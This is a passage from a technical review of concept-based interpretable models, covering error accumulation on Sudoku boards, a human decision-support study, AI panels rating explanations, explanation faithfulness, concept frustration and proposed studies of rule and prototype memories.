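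A second benchmark uses Sudoku boards with one concept for each row, column and block, 27 in all. A board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true, so small errors add up. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept (1 − 0.99²⁷), and at 3%, 56% do. In the experiment, lowering the image resolution reduced each concept's accuracy by only a few percentage points but raised the share of boards with an error from a quarter to more than half.

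The models could leave uncertain boards to a person, as long as they were 99% accurate on the boards they kept. Without corrections, the CBM handled 80% of the boards at the higher resolution and 59% at the lower one. A network without concepts handled less than 5% at either. Splitting the task into concepts clearly helped here, but long rules in a rule memory have the same weakness as the boards. CMR's rule for the sooty albatross has 112 conditions. With independent errors of 3% per concept, the model would detect all 112 for only about 3% of the birds that truly fit the rule. Real errors tend to occur together, so the actual share may be higher.

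### People who decide with a model's help

In the decision-support study by Bogani and colleagues, 705 people, after exclusions, made the final decisions. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items and got no feedback on their answers. The model was an ordinary CBM with six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that it classified eight of the ten correctly.

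They assigned people to four groups. One group worked alone, one received the model's answer, one also received its concepts, and one could change those concepts and watch the answer update. The table shows the share of correct decisions, in percent:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

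People with the concepts did clearly better than people without help, and slightly better than the model's own 80%, but neither concept group differed significantly from the group that received only the answer. On sparrows, the concept groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the answer-only group did not. This does not show that the concepts added anything to the answer, because the direct comparison found no reliable difference.

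Seeing or editing concepts seemed to help in some cases. When the model misclassified an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. On sparrows, the group with editable concepts reached 86% accuracy once Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited anything. Its advantage over the answer-only group was then barely statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who remained may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable gain on emails.

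The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow experiment, most of them for failing attention checks. The group without help lost far more people than the others, so the researchers assigned the last 151 to specific groups instead of at random. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400.

Wrong concepts may also affect trust in right answers. When the model classified a sparrow correctly but got more of the concepts wrong, people who could only look at the concepts tended to reject its answer more often, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and the trend within each group was not significant, so the evidence is weak.

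The study also shows that people can disagree about what a concept means. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the chosen items and agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. If people disagree this often about email concepts such as "operational tone", a model has no single intended meaning to match.

The researchers chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. People could therefore notice when the model missed a striped chest, but not when it predicted the stripes correctly from some other part of the bird.

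### AI panels that judge explanations

Studies with people are slow, so Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) tested in *CBX-Bench* whether AI models can judge explanations instead. They first collected judgments from people, mostly students. Participants saw two explanations for the same photograph side by side, each from a different concept-based model and listing up to five concepts with their weights. They chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, which covered 300 photographs. All three agreed on only 31% of the comparisons, and 12% had no majority.

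A panel of five small AI models then rated each explanation separately from 1 to 9. The panel's score is the sum of the five ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (sum − 5) / 40

For example, ratings of 7, 6, 8, 7 and 6 add up to 34 and give a score of 0.725. When most people preferred one explanation, the panel preferred the same one 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 83.3% when people were unanimous. When the researchers included ties, agreement was 56.9%, compared with 34.9% by chance.

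These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Karadag and colleagues chose the rating scale and the way of combining ratings that agreed best with the same human judgments. They rated explanations separately, which avoids an order effect. When they showed the AI models two explanations at once, swapping the order changed the preferred explanation in 17% to 33% of cases.

The panel's rankings differ from rankings by accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, the most accurate of five models, at 84.1%, received the lowest explanation score, 0.37. CaBM, which was 75.1% accurate, received the highest, 0.74. Three CBX-Bench researchers also helped develop CaBM. It was not part of the human study, so its first place depends entirely on the panel's judgment.

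### Why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used. The panel cannot check this, because it receives only the photograph, the true and predicted classes, and the top concepts with their weights. Its instructions include a criterion called "concept faithfulness", but it covers only whether the weights look plausible.

Suppose two models explain "zebra" with "has stripes" and "has hooves", using the same weights, but one model's encoder responds to stripes and the other's to grass. For a zebra in tall grass, the panel receives the same information about both models, so neither the panel nor people in its position would have a basis for rating one above the other. Karadag and colleagues accept that a top rank does not prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

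Ratings by people can have the same gap. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visible features, whether they faithfully described the image, and whether they had a causal relationship to the prediction. The volunteers could judge whether an orange beak is a sensible reason to call a bird a puffin, but they could not test whether the beak had affected the model's answer.

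Conversely, an explanation can look wrong but describe the calculation correctly. The model of Gong and colleagues approximates CLIP's encoding of an image by a weighted sum of encodings of short phrases, and computes its answer from that sum. One of the top three phrases for a photograph of a Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The phrase did contribute to the answer, although it describes the breed poorly. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the image and measure the effect, as in the occlusion tests on CUB.

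### Concept frustration

A different kind of test compares the relations among a model's concepts with patterns in its internal representation. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks, but on a round Earth both shrink as a traveller goes deeper underground. Depth, a concept this person is missing, disturbs the expected relation between the two distances.

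To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues represent each known concept as a direction in the internal numbers of an existing model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these numbers down into simpler features, supplies further directions without labels. Two known concepts r and l and an unlabelled direction j are "frustrated" if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj)

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two concepts and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unlabelled direction. All similarities lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and −0.5 and −0.8 to depth. The product of the last two is +0.4, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the three are frustrated with a strength of 0.4. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest such strength, and the overall score is the average across all pairs. Frustration is not a logical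 contradiction, since all three relations hold on a round Earth. It indicates that the known concepts leave something out.

Ordinary geometric similarity did not detect frustration in the experiments. Parisini and colleagues instead used a task-dependent similarity. They trained a separate network to predict the answer and gave more weight to directions that changed its prediction, especially where that prediction was uncertain. Two directions then count as similar if they tend to change the answer in the same way.

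For data that follow a simple linear model with normally distributed concepts, they also derived the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / U)

T₁ is the information about the answer in the known concepts, and T₃ is the part of the missing concepts' information that can be inferred from the known ones. T₂ is positive if T₁ and T₃ reinforce each other and negative if they conflict. U is the information that can't be inferred from the known concepts, plus noise. With T₁ = 4, T₃ = 1 and U = 1, the best accuracy is 88.5% if T₂ is 1 and 83.3% if it is −1.

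Experiments on 600 synthetic datasets were consistent with this account. CBMs were less accurate when the missing concepts were frustrating than when they reinforced the known ones, while a network without concepts was about equally accurate in both cases. Frustration also made the CBMs' concept predictions less accurate and distorted the relations among them.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. For detecting sarcastic headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was sentiment intensity. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.0488) and came from ten training runs on overlapping data, so they are encouraging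 but not strong.

No people took part in this research either, and the sentiment concepts came from another AI model. Frustration can be a sign that a concept is missing, but it does not test what evidence the model uses to detect a concept. For example, if stripes and grass always occurred together, a stripe detector and a grass detector could have much the same relations to the other concepts.

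### What a test of a memory would need to measure

None of these tests included a memory model, so it is still unknown whether a readable rulebook or a table of prototypes helps people more than a plain list of concepts does.

A study of rulebooks could begin by measuring whether people can predict the model's behaviour. Participants would receive the rules and a set of concept values, then predict the answer. The researchers would need to separate cases where all the rules give the same answer from cases where the answer depends on which rule the selector picks.

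Researchers could also plant faulty rules, such as a rule for the sum 8 that also accepts 3 + 4. They should count how many faulty rules participants find and how many correct rules they wrongly change. Because an edited rule affects every later prediction, the researchers would have to measure accuracy on new images after each edit. If participants wrongly changed correct rules as often as those in Bogani and colleagues' study wrongly changed correct concept values, the damage could be much greater.

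A separate study is needed to test whether people notice when a concept has the wrong meaning. Researchers could train two models with identical rulebooks but different encoders, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to grass. Participants would predict what each model will output for a horse in a meadow. Anyone who saw only the rules would have to make the same prediction for both models, so their confidence would show how much a readable rule can mislead people.

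For a prototype table, the planted errors should include both wrong concept names and correct names that rest on the wrong evidence. Colamonaco and colleagues tested only wrong names, and had no outside participants search for them. Participants should also choose the prototype that a new image part most resembles, so that researchers can compare their choices with the selector's. Testing tables of different sizes would show how quickly checking becomes slower or less careful as rows are added.

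Either study would need a comparison group that gets the same concepts without the memory, since any benefit might otherwise come from the concepts alone. The main analysis should also include people who never open the memory. If many users ignore it, it would help less in practice than results from the most active users suggest.
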